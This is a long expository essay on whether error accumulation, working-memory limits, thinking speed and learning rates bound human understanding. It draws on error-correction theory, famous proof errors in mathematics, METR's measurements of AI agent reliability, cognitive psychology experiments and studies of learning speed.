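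A second check that catches 90% of the remaining errors cuts the error rate to 0.01%, and a third cuts it to 0.001%. The person then does four times the work per step and has an even chance of finishing about 69,000 steps without an error. Each extra check adds the same amount of work per step but multiplies the length of chain the person can finish by ten, so the total work grows only slightly faster than the length of the chain.

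These calculations assume that the checker can be trusted to work independently each time. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) deals with a harder case, in which every part of the system is unreliable, including the parts that do the checking. The simplest remedy is to build three copies of a component and take a majority vote. If each copy errs 1% of the time, independently, the majority errs only about 0.03% of the time. But the device that counts the votes can fail too, and if it fails 1% of the time, the result is no more reliable than a single copy.

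Von Neumann avoided relying on a single final vote by replacing each wire with a large bundle of wires carrying the same signal. He also added stages that pulled a bundle back towards agreement whenever some of its wires had gone wrong. Enough redundancy can drive the probability of error towards zero, as Leverentz and Thomas (2018) summarise in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*. The individual components have to be reasonably good, because very noisy ones corrupt the signal faster than the extra stages can restore it.

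Von Neumann was not satisfied with this scheme as a theory of the brain. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that it needed better neurons than von Neumann could expect to find in a real brain. The computer scientist Péter Gács (1986) writes that reliable computing with unreliable parts must use massive parallelism, and that stored information decays unless the system actively maintains it. A mind can therefore become more accurate, but only by using more hardware or time, which are the resources that Deutsch's definition of universality sets aside.

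Repeated checking stops helping when the checks miss the same errors. Suppose again that a check catches 90% of errors. If each error has a one-in-ten chance of slipping past each check, a second check will catch most of the rest. But if a tenth of the errors come from a misconception that the checker shares, further checks will catch none of them. The first check gives the same result in both cases. In the second case, the error rate stays at 0.1%, and the chain has only an even chance of reaching 693 steps.

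A check misses other errors because it doesn't cover them. For example, someone can verify every line of a calculation without noticing that it answers the wrong question. Working-memory overload may cause both kinds of mistake, since a person who loses track of a condition while reasoning can lose track of it again while checking.

### Errors in published mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to study how errors affect human reasoning, because its arguments are long and mathematicians agree on what counts as a mistake. The longest well-known case is the classification of the finite simple groups, a theorem that lists every such group. Groups are the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. Solomon reports in *The Classification of Finite Simple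 Groups* that the original proof was scattered over hundreds of journal articles, some of which cited articles that were never published.

Michael Aschbacher, one of the main contributors, at first dated the completion of the proof to the summer of 1980, in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*. One part of the proof covered a family called the quasithin groups. Geoff Mason announced a solution for this part in about 1980 but never published it. He slowly circulated a large manuscript, section by section, and Aschbacher explains in *Quasithin Groups* (1998) that people had realised it was incomplete only in the previous few years. Aschbacher thought Mason could have finished the proof with enough work, but Mason had moved on to another subject.

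Aschbacher and Stephen Smith started a new proof in January 1996, according to a second paper titled *Quasithin Groups* (1998). They published it in two volumes in 2004. In an article that year, excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that mathematicians had found other gaps over the previous twenty years and closed most of them quickly. Meanwhile, they had used the theorem to settle nearly all the major problems in finite group theory that were open before 1980.

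For 24 years, then, a whole field relied on a theorem without a complete proof. The theorem was true, and filling the gap revealed no missing group. The formula, which treats any single error as fatal, predicts a much worse outcome for a proof of thousands of pages. Aschbacher (2005), in *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, says that nobody can write a very long, complicated argument without error. But mathematicians can repair most errors, because they usually understand why a result should hold and can find another way to prove it.

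Repairing the proof of the classification of finite simple groups has been slow. In 1982 Solomon joined a project to write out the whole proof in one place, and by 2018 the group had published seven of twelve planned volumes. The rewritten proof has mistakes of its own. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues (2022) keep a running list of them in *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* and thank more than a dozen mathematicians for finding them.

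The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky described worse experiences in a lecture, *Univalent Foundations* (2014). He begins with a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch that contained a mistake in its first lemma (a smaller result on which a main proof depends). The replacement for one paragraph of Bloch's proof took 30 pages and did not become public until 1993.

Voevodsky's approach avoided Bloch's lemma by relying on a paper he had written in 1992–93. Several groups of mathematicians studied that paper in seminars and used it in their work. Voevodsky did not discover that a key lemma was false until 1999–2000, when he lectured on the paper while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A weaker lemma was enough, and he published the correction in 2006.

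The other case was a 1989 paper by Voevodsky and Michael Kapranov. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that its main result could not be true. He could not say where the proof went wrong, and Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and persuaded each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky kept believing the result until the autumn of 2013.

Voevodsky thought mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. That would explain how several seminars could read the same paper and miss the same mistake. The readers shared a reason not to look closely, so their readings were not independent checks.

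The experience changed what Voevodsky worked on. He wanted to develop a more complicated theory, but he could not see how he would ever be sure it was right, and he largely gave up following his curiosity. He turned to proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations*, an introduction to his work, gives his estimate that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification. If that were accurate, automating all the checking would make the work up to 20 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

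The estimate is one man's impression, and the cases above are famous because they were unusual, so neither gives a general error rate for mathematics. But Voevodsky's story is good evidence that error can stop a very able person from pursuing a theory he was otherwise equipped to develop. It also supports Deutsch, because a tool removed the obstacle. By 2014 Voevodsky was using a proof assistant for his mathematics and no longer worried constantly about mistakes.

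### Failure rates of AI agents

AI agents carry out a task through many actions of their own, and researchers have directly measured how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected tasks in software and related fields and recorded how long people took to do them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes.

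In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) noticed that the results resembled radioactive decay and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. This gives the formula (1 − p)ⁿ with minutes in place of steps, and makes the 50% time horizon the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-day tasks.

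The model predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the horizon for 90% about a seventh, and the horizon for 99% about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of an hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute. The METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a somewhat steeper drop than the model predicts, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

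People did not fit the model either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% chance of success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which comes from halving the chance of success with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

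He also offers a more mundane explanation, that the human data mix people of different ability. Suppose one worker has a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing, and another has a 30% chance. Their average success rate is 60% after one hour, and a constant failure rate would reduce that to 13% after four. The true average after four hours is 33%, nearly all of it due to the better worker. The failure rate therefore appears to fall with time, even though each worker's rate stays the same.

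Tasks can create the same illusion if some are riskier per minute than others, and the debate about Ord's model has since centred on this possibility. By February 2026 Ord had concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. Fergus Hamilton fitted curves in which a shape value of 1 means a constant failure rate and a lower value means a falling one. The values were about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports both findings and then proves that such curves cannot show whether failure rates fall within individual tasks, because a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising rates can produce exactly the same curve.

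An agent that fails a task once tends to fail it every time, which looks more like a gap in its abilities than a random slip. If failures were random slips, repeated attempts at the same task would often have different outcomes. In METR's data, all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

Zhao used this agreement between runs to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task, and found no clear fall for any model. The rate seemed to rise for five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases. That result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and it disappears in the newer release when the analysis includes only tasks that people had been timed on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a failure rate that accelerates, with performance sometimes collapsing within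 16 steps. Ord's half-life is still a useful rule of thumb, but nobody has established that it describes what happens within a single task.

Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal tasks by making every step the same. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of its totals right.

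The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, it was less accurate than at the start, so length alone caused part of the decline. Larger models were just as prone to repeat the pattern of their own errors.

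Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem and could do far more steps at once. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If a run of 2,100 steps succeeds half the time, the model makes about one error in 3,000 steps. These 2025 models differ in more than their use of written reasoning, so a closer comparison is between DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly and failed at even four steps, and its reasoning version, R1, which managed over 100. R1 does more work per step and makes fewer errors, as error correction would lead one to expect.

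### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Newer models still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and given four tries they got at least one right in every family. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The best model scored 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

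Compounding alone would produce a drop of roughly this size, because four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, are all right about 89% of the time. A 3% error rate is surprising on such easy material. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved looking at images. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text, presumably because reasoning cannot recover a detail that the model misperceived at the start.

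The models would probably do better on ordinary easy questions than on this exam, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. They also chose tasks that most people can do, but not necessarily every time, and a person who counted mugs and read neon signs for hours would make mistakes too.

### Whether error limits people or machines more

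In mathematics, errors now probably limit people more than machines. A machine can write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and correct whatever the checker rejects. Models of the same generation as those that miscounted mugs have helped produce computer-checked proofs of major results. People can use Lean too, but they are slow to translate their arguments into it, and most published mathematics has never been checked by a computer.

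Where no easy and reliable check exists, the evidence points weakly the other way. As tasks get longer, people's success rate falls more slowly than that of the agents METR tested, though part of the difference may come from mixing people of different ability. When METR's researchers reviewed failed attempts by older agents, they noticed that the agents struggled most without clear feedback. Misreading images is also a clear weakness of current models, because every later step builds on the mistake.

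A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person could check each step hundreds of times and still finish first. That would nearly eliminate random slips but do little about blind spots, which METR's repeated runs suggest are a large part of the problem. Blind spots also affect the estimate by one of Deutsch's allies that a sufficiently fast AGI would be worth about a thousand people. A thousand copies of one model would tend to miss the same errors because they share the same training. People with different educations would have fewer blind spots in common, but this would help only if they checked the work instead of relying on the author's reputation, as Voevodsky's readers did.

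## Laboratory measurements of working memory and thinking speed

Mistakes in a long argument often come from losing track of a condition. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have measured how much a person can keep track of, usually with a digit-span test. The experimenter reads out random digits, one a second, and the person repeats them in order. In a common version, the next list is one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. The person's span is the length at which they succeed half the time, which for most adults is about seven digits.

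Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, asked whether short-term memory is limited by the amount of information or the number of items. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A random binary digit (0 or 1) carries one bit, and a word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about ten. People can repeat about five such words, or about 50 bits, but only about nine binary digits, or nine bits, so memory does not have a fixed capacity in bits.

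Miller concluded that the limit is on the number of chunks, which are familiar groups that a person handles as one item, and that people can remember more by packing more into each chunk. His example was the psychologist Sidney Smith, who learned to turn short runs of binary digits into single numbers, such as 101 into 5, and could then repeat about 40 binary digits.

### From seven items to four

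A span of seven probably overstates how much people can hold in mind at once, because they silently repeat the digits and group them. In "The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory" (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that made repeating and grouping difficult, and arrived at a limit of about four chunks. In one common design, several coloured squares flash on a screen. One square then returns, sometimes in a new colour, and the person says whether it has changed.

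Suppose the person remembers K of the N squares and guesses about the rest. Guessing adds the same amount to the share of real changes they report (H) and to how often they report a change when nothing changed (F). Subtracting F from H therefore removes the effect of guessing and leaves K/N, so K = N × (H − F). Someone who sees eight squares, reports 70% of the changes and raises a false alarm 20% of the time when nothing changed therefore remembers about four.

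In *The Magical Mystery Four*, Cowan later put the limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults. Chase and Ericsson (1980) had already reached a similar figure in *Skilled Memory*. They pointed out that a span is the length at which people fail half the time, and that people can retain only about three or four items almost every time.

Estimates of working memory capacity still depend somewhat on what one counts. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared Cowan's model with an older one that allows seven units. The models may differ because people also use attention for the mental operations they are applying. Viewing time may also explain the difference, but in one of the study's tasks, estimated capacity was the same whether people viewed the material briefly or for longer.

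*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) examines what goes wrong when working memory is full. Participants memorized lists of words and were then tested on one word at random. They made more errors on longer lists, but they nearly always confused the right word with another from the same list. They remembered which words they had seen but lost track of where each one belonged. Oberauer infers that working memory limits how many temporary links a person can maintain, such as the link between a word and its place in the list. This is more worrying for understanding than a limit on items would be, because an explanation consists largely of links.

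### How many variables people can relate at once

The psychologist Graeme Halford tried to measure directly how many variables a person can relate at the same time. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed that a problem is harder to think about when it requires a person to relate more variables at once. "Larger than" relates two things, a + b = c relates three numbers, and the proportion a/b = c/d relates four.

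To test this, Halford, Baker and colleagues (*How many variables can humans process?*, 2005) needed problems that people could not solve one piece at a time. They chose statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. If this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, freshness and flavour have a two-way interaction. If the size of that difference also depends on whether the cakes are iced, the interaction is three-way. Each further variable adds another dependence.

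The participants were 30 academics who were used to interpreting data of this kind. They saw bar graphs about fictitious variables and had to complete sentences describing the patterns they showed. For example, they had to indicate whether the difference between fresh and frozen cakes grows or shrinks from chocolate to carrot. The researchers timed them and asked how confident they were in each answer.

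Every variable had two possible values, so a graph of a three-way interaction needed eight bars, a four-way interaction 16 and a five-way interaction 32. Harder problems would therefore normally also contain more material. To separate difficulty from the amount of material, the researchers mainly compared problems with the same number of bars and similar amounts of text. For example, two separate two-way interactions needed as many bars as one three-way interaction.

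Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and less confident too. On five-way interactions they did no better than chance. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news release about the experiment, participants made comments such as "I kept losing information" after the hardest problems. Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

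A test of thirty people on one kind of graph is limited evidence for a general law. But the participants were trained and had the data in front of them, so neither inexperience with graphs nor forgetting the numbers explains the result well.

Suppose a phenomenon has five causes and the effect of each depends on all the others. Anyone who leaves out one cause will sometimes get the wrong answer, and on Halford's evidence nobody can consider all five together. People would probably simplify the problem, though a mind that could hold ten variables at once would not need to. The University of Queensland (2005) reported a warning that overloaded workers may simplify a task by ignoring some aspects of it, and so make the wrong decision.

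Some engineers already design around the four-variable limit. *An alternative to the black box* describes machine-learned strategies for scheduling jobs, written as a tree of simple questions. The paper cites research on the limit and allows at most three variables beyond the first question, so that people can follow the logic.

However, a person with a pencil can calculate a five-way interaction quite easily. A two-way interaction is a difference between two differences, (a − b) − (c − d), and a five-way interaction is a sum of 32 numbers, half of them with minus signs. But the academics could not see how the pattern fitted together, and Deutsch's thesis is about that kind of understanding.

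### The student who learned to remember 79 digits

People can learn to put much more into each chunk, which is the best objection to all these measurements. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon report that a student raised his digit span from 7 to 79 with more than 230 hours of practice. The student was Faloon, whom Ericsson describes in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as a typical undergraduate.

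Chase and Ericsson asked Faloon after each trial what he had been thinking. On the fourth day, he explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth, his digit span jumped because he had begun to think of the digits as running times. He was a very good long-distance runner, and he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he used ages for groups of digits that could not be times, remembering 896 as a very old man of 89.6.

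They then tested whether this trick explained his performance. When they gave him lists without obvious running times, his span at the start of the session fell almost to its level before training. He recovered somewhat by finding new groupings and by converting impossible times to possible ones, such as 5:64 to 6:04. When every group could be a running time, his span rose from about 15 digits to 19.5.

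By then he had learned to store most of the digits quickly in long-term memory, rather than working memory, and to find them again. In another test, he had to recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before repeating the list, and he forgot little except the last few digits. With enough practice, he could recall more than 90% of the digits from an hour-long session after it had ended.

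His working memory doesn't seem to have grown. He nearly always grouped the digits in threes and fours, and he never put more than four groups in a cluster, so he had to arrange the clusters into larger ones. After three months of practice on digits, his span for consonants was still about six. Chess masters have a similarly narrow skill. After looking at a position of 32 pieces for five seconds, they can reproduce nearly all of it, while a novice places three or four pieces. The masters lose most of this advantage if the pieces are placed at random.

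The study is good evidence that a person can, with practice, reach more than ten times the ordinary span without any change in the brain's basic capacity. But it followed only one volunteer. Remembering a list is also easier in one respect than understanding a theory, because the groups of digits are unrelated and Faloon never had to think about two of them together.

### Whether every explanation breaks into small chunks

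If a chunk can hold four smaller chunks, each of which holds four more, then d levels of chunks cover 4ᵈ items. Four levels cover 256 items, and ten cover about a million. Mathematics seems to work similarly. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes an analysis of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. If one keeps replacing the named concepts in a definition with their own definitions, its length grows exponentially with the number of levels, but the definition as mathematicians write it stays roughly the same length at every level.

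This strongly supports Deutsch. A mathematician who can hold only four chunks in working memory can work with objects whose full description would fill a library, if someone has named the parts well and the mathematician has had time to learn the names.

But using a chunk hides what is inside it. Halford and colleagues give the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. Someone can treat speed as a single quantity, like the position of a needle on a dial, which frees room for other variables. To work out how speed changes when the distance doubles and the time stays the same, they have to unpack it into three variables again. Chunking therefore works when a person can ignore the inside of each chunk while thinking about the whole, and fails if the details inside every chunk matter to every other chunk.

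Even a high-order interaction may have a simple explanation. For example, suppose a light with 20 switches is on whenever an odd number of them are up. The positions of any 19 switches give no information about whether the light is on, so all 20 variables matter jointly. Yet the rule is easy to understand, and people can apply it by checking the switches one at a time and remembering only whether the number up so far is odd or even. Halford's limit applies to relations that people have to grasp all at once, and a good explanation can turn such a relation into a series of easy steps.

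Most possible rules have no such shortcut. Any rule that turns n yes-or-no inputs into a single output can be built from steps that combine two values at a time, so in one sense every rule breaks into tiny pieces. But in 1949 Claude Shannon showed that most rules need roughly 2ⁿ/n of these steps, which is about 52,000 for 20 inputs and 36 million for 30. Deutsch could fairly reply that these rules are arbitrary tables with nothing to explain. The disagreement is about whether the world also contains rules that have a pattern but whose shortest explanation is still too complex for a human mind.

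Nobody is likely to settle this by proof. In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that, above a certain level of complexity, a given set of axioms cannot prove that any particular object has no shorter description. So when people fail to simplify something, they can rarely rule out a simpler account.

Experiments could provide some evidence of explanations that people cannot break down. Suppose a machine predicts some phenomenon very accurately. Experts could spend years looking for an account they can follow, using whatever notation and tools they like, and then compare its accuracy with the machine's. Researchers could also limit how many variables the machine's model may combine at once. If the model's accuracy fell sharply under a limit of four, and experts still could not match the machine's original accuracy after decades of work, that would be fairly good evidence of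 such an explanation.

In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues used a model that combined at most two variables at a time to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was about as accurate as models that no one could interpret. If many medical problems are like this, four variables at a time are plenty. But nobody has found a comparably simple model for recognising objects in photographs. People recognise objects effortlessly, though they can't explain how they do it in terms of individual points of light.

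### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated how quickly people turn information into action. They calculated the rate from the number of different outcomes a person could have produced and the time taken. Choosing among M equally likely outcomes in t seconds gives a rate of log₂(M)/t bits per second.

An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist works at about ten bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters.

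Finger speed does not seem to be what limits people. In 2023 Tommy Cherry solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds inspecting it. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or 2⁶⁵, so he took in 65 bits during the inspection, at 11.8 bits a second. A competitor in another contest memorised the order of 52 cards in 12.74 seconds. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, which gives 17.7 bits a second.

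Zheng and Meister's other figures range from about five bits a second, for pressing the right button in response to a signal, to between 30 and 50, for recognising objects. Their table gives two figures for speech, about 13 bits a second for following a talk in English and 39 from a study of 17 languages. Much of the difference comes from how much predictability each calculation takes into account. The first uses the estimate of one bit per character, which reflects everything that makes English easy to guess, while the second considers only the preceding syllable. Ten bits a second is therefore a rough order of magnitude.

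Xie and Alanwar report that the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the figure omits the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand or walk would give a vastly higher rate. Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, though.

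A bigger problem for the present question is that the measure counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper about brain implants, explains. It leaves out how hard a typist hits a key and how hard anyone thinks. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so choosing one takes roughly five bits. A grandmaster who thinks for three minutes works at about 0.03 bits a second, while a beginner who moves after five seconds works at one bit a second, over 30 times the grandmaster's rate.

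Zheng and Meister present evidence that people think about one thing at a time. When people have to do two tasks at once, they typically start the second only after a delay. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining several lines of play in parallel, as a computer can, would give them a great advantage. Zheng and Meister also predict that a brain implant would let a person communicate with a computer at only about ten bits a second, because the person's thinking, rather than the connection, limits the speed.

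### How much a person takes in over a lifetime

Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day for 70 years is awake for about 1.47 billion seconds. At ten bits a second, they take in about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 2 gigabytes. In the typist's English, that is nearly three billion words, or about 29,000 books of 100,000 words each. Even for a person who lives to 100 and never sleeps, Zheng and Meister calculate a total of less than 4 gigabytes.

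In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people remember of what they take in. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes to days later. The tests were sensitive, often using multiple-choice questions so that even a vague memory would help. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen or heard the material showed how much they had learned.

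People retained about two bits per second of study, whatever the material. At that rate, a person would retain about 2.9 × 10⁹ bits, or 370 megabytes, over the same 70 years. Merkle gives a lifetime total of somewhat over 10⁹ bits and considers it accurate only to within a factor of ten. Although Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle, two quite different methods both give totals small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick.

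The brain has far more storage than this. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons by some five bits for each, which gives an upper limit of more than 50 terabytes. They concede that the senses might fill some of this space without people noticing, but know of no convincing account of how. Kittens raised among vertical stripes do develop differently wired brains, but Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens have learned only about two bits about the angles of lines.

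These figures fit Deutsch's remark that people don't use all of their memory. They also suggest that more memory would help little unless people could fill it faster. The lifetime total limits breadth more than depth, because a single theory rarely needs more than a few books. A person has time to read everything essential about quantum mechanics many times over, but only a small part of a large research library. A faster reader would therefore have the clearest advantage in connecting distant fields.

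### Differences between people, and attempts at training

People with more working memory reason better on average, as we would expect if working memory limits what people understand. *The Impact of Symmetry* cites a meta-analysis of many studies that found a correlation of 0.47 between working memory and reasoning, after correcting for measurement error. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation they have in common, about 22%. Even the studies with the strongest links found no more than 50%.

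*Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention* reports stable links between attention, memory and reasoning in both children and adults. Attention was related to reasoning only so far as it supported memory. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* emphasises, based on its experiments, how much of people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems is not explained by working memory capacity. Both conclusions are compatible with a correlation of 0.47.

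A correlation doesn't show that a larger working memory causes better reasoning, but training seems a natural way to test whether it does. In 2008 the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practice on a demanding memory task raised scores on reasoning tests, and this prompted much more research. Later results have mostly been disappointing. In *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?*, people improved on the working-memory tasks they had practised but got no better at analogies. A 2016 meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues covered 87 publications and found no convincing evidence that training improves reasoning in general.

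Faloon's performance with consonants suggests that practice may teach people tricks for particular tasks without increasing their underlying capacity. If so, the training studies never tested how a larger working memory would affect reasoning, so they cannot show that working memory has little effect on it. They do suggest that people cannot gain a larger working memory simply by practising.

We also can't infer much from the correlation about a machine that holds 50 chunks at once, because nearly all the people measured hold between three and five. Ten times the capacity might allow entirely new kinds of understanding, or it might add little once a mind has good chunks. Comparing people with apes, whose working memory seems smaller, widens the range, but apes also differ from people in many other ways.

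### Minutes in a laboratory and years of study

Most of these experiments last minutes or hours, and the researchers choose unfamiliar material so that participants can't use what they already know. Scientists, by contrast, spend years on one subject, write things down, and use concepts that earlier scientists invented to make the subject manageable. Nobody has tested Halford's participants on five-way interactions after giving them five years, plenty of paper and the freedom to invent new notation. His experiment measures what people can do at first, and provides little evidence of what they could do after such preparation.

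The history of notation suggests that people can do a lot to work around the limits of working memory. As Xie and Alanwar recall, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that good notation works "by relieving the brain of all unnecessary work". In 1865 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electricity and magnetism in 20 equations with 20 unknown quantities, far more than anyone can hold in mind at once. About 20 years later, Oliver Heaviside rewrote the core of the theory as four equations by using vectors, which treat a quantity's three components in space as a single object. The physics was the same, but each symbol now stood for several of the old ones.

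Paper does not remove the limit on how many things a person can relate at once. It stores the 20 equations, but a physicist still has to work out how they fit together a few at a time, and Halford's academics had their graphs in front of them when they lost track. Heaviside's version helped because it reduced the number of things to relate. Finding it took an unusually able person and two decades, but a physics student can now learn to use the four equations in one university course.

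## Studies of learning speed and the years needed to reach a research frontier

A course that takes one student a term may take another a year. In 1963 the American psychologist John Carroll built a theory of schooling on this observation. Teachers often think of aptitude as how far a pupil can go in a subject, but Carroll defined it as the time a pupil needs to learn something when the teaching is good. In Educational Psychology Interactive's *Overview of Classroom Processes* (2006), his formula reads:

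School learning = f(time spent / time needed)

A pupil learns the material fully if they spend all the time they need, but only part of it if they spend half that time. The time spent depends on the hours the school allows and on the pupil's perseverance, which is close to the motivation that Deutsch stresses. The time needed depends partly on the teaching, and EduTech Wiki's *Carroll model of school learning* notes that poor instruction increases it.

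This fraction can express both sides of the dispute about universality. If Deutsch is right, the time needed is finite for every person and every explanation, so anyone who keeps learning will eventually understand any given explanation. His critics reply that the time needed may be longer than a lifetime. McGinn's cognitive closure would correspond to an infinite time needed.

The formula cannot show which of them is right. Calling a failing pupil slow assumes that the pupil would eventually succeed. Someone who still doesn't understand a theory after ten years might need an eleventh year or might never understand it, and their record so far would be the same in either case.

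### Mastery learning and the gap between slow and fast pupils

The psychologist Benjamin Bloom turned Carroll's model into a teaching method called mastery learning. The teacher divides a course into short units and tests the class after each one. Students who fall below a set standard get more help and more time before they move on. In "Learning for Mastery" (1968), Bloom argued that over 90% of students could master what schools teach.

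Bloom estimated that the slowest few per cent of pupils initially take about five times as long to learn as the fastest few per cent, and he expected good teaching to nearly eliminate the difference. The educational researcher Marshall Arlin tested this in 1984 and found that differences in learning time persisted as pupils worked through a series of units. Mastery learning can bring slow pupils up to the standard, but they need extra hours to reach it.

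Bloom's "The 2 Sigma Problem" (1984) reported that the average pupil with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations above the average pupil in an ordinary class, better than about 98% of that class. Mastery learning in a class of normal size gave about half that gain. Later estimates are much smaller. James Kulik and colleagues (1990) averaged 108 evaluations of mastery programmes and found a gain of about half a standard deviation. Robert Slavin (1987), who counted only studies lasting at least four weeks, found almost no gain on standardised tests. Kurt VanLehn (2011) estimated the gain from tutoring at 0.79 standard deviations, and a 2020 review of randomised trials by Andre Nickow and colleagues estimated it at 0.37, enough to lift an average pupil above about 64% of the class.

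These studies measured scores, so they do not directly show how much time anyone needs. But they give little reason to think that better teaching alone would make slow learners fast.

### Whether students learn at the same rate

Teaching software records every answer, which has since made it possible to measure learning speed directly. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.3 million answers from 6,946 learners, using 27 datasets that covered mathematics, science and languages from late elementary school to college. The team had hoped to find fast learners and study what they did differently, but according to The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner*, the team could not find any.

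They divided each course into small skills. To work out 10 − 3 × 7, for example, a student has to know to multiply first, and then how to subtract a larger number from a smaller one. The software usually gave students several problems for each skill, with immediate feedback and hints on request. For every student, the researchers estimated a starting level and a rate of improvement:

log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

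The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and 1.39 when p is 80%. The full model also allows some skills to be harder, or slower to learn, than others.

Most students had already attended a lecture or done some reading on the topic, but the typical student still got only 65% of first attempts right and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%, which the study counted as mastery. Students at the 25th percentile of starting level began at 55% and needed about 13 attempts, while those at the 75th percentile began at 75% and needed fewer than four. Learning rates hardly varied. From the same starting level, a slower learner needed 7.9 attempts and a faster one 6.9.

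Students therefore still differed greatly in Carroll's sense, since some needed more than three times as much practice as others. But nearly all of the difference came from where they started. Koedinger and colleagues suspect that the students who started higher had practised more beforehand. They cite research on mentally rotating shapes in which children and adults followed the same learning curve, if one assumed that the adults had already had about 2,000 more opportunities to practise.

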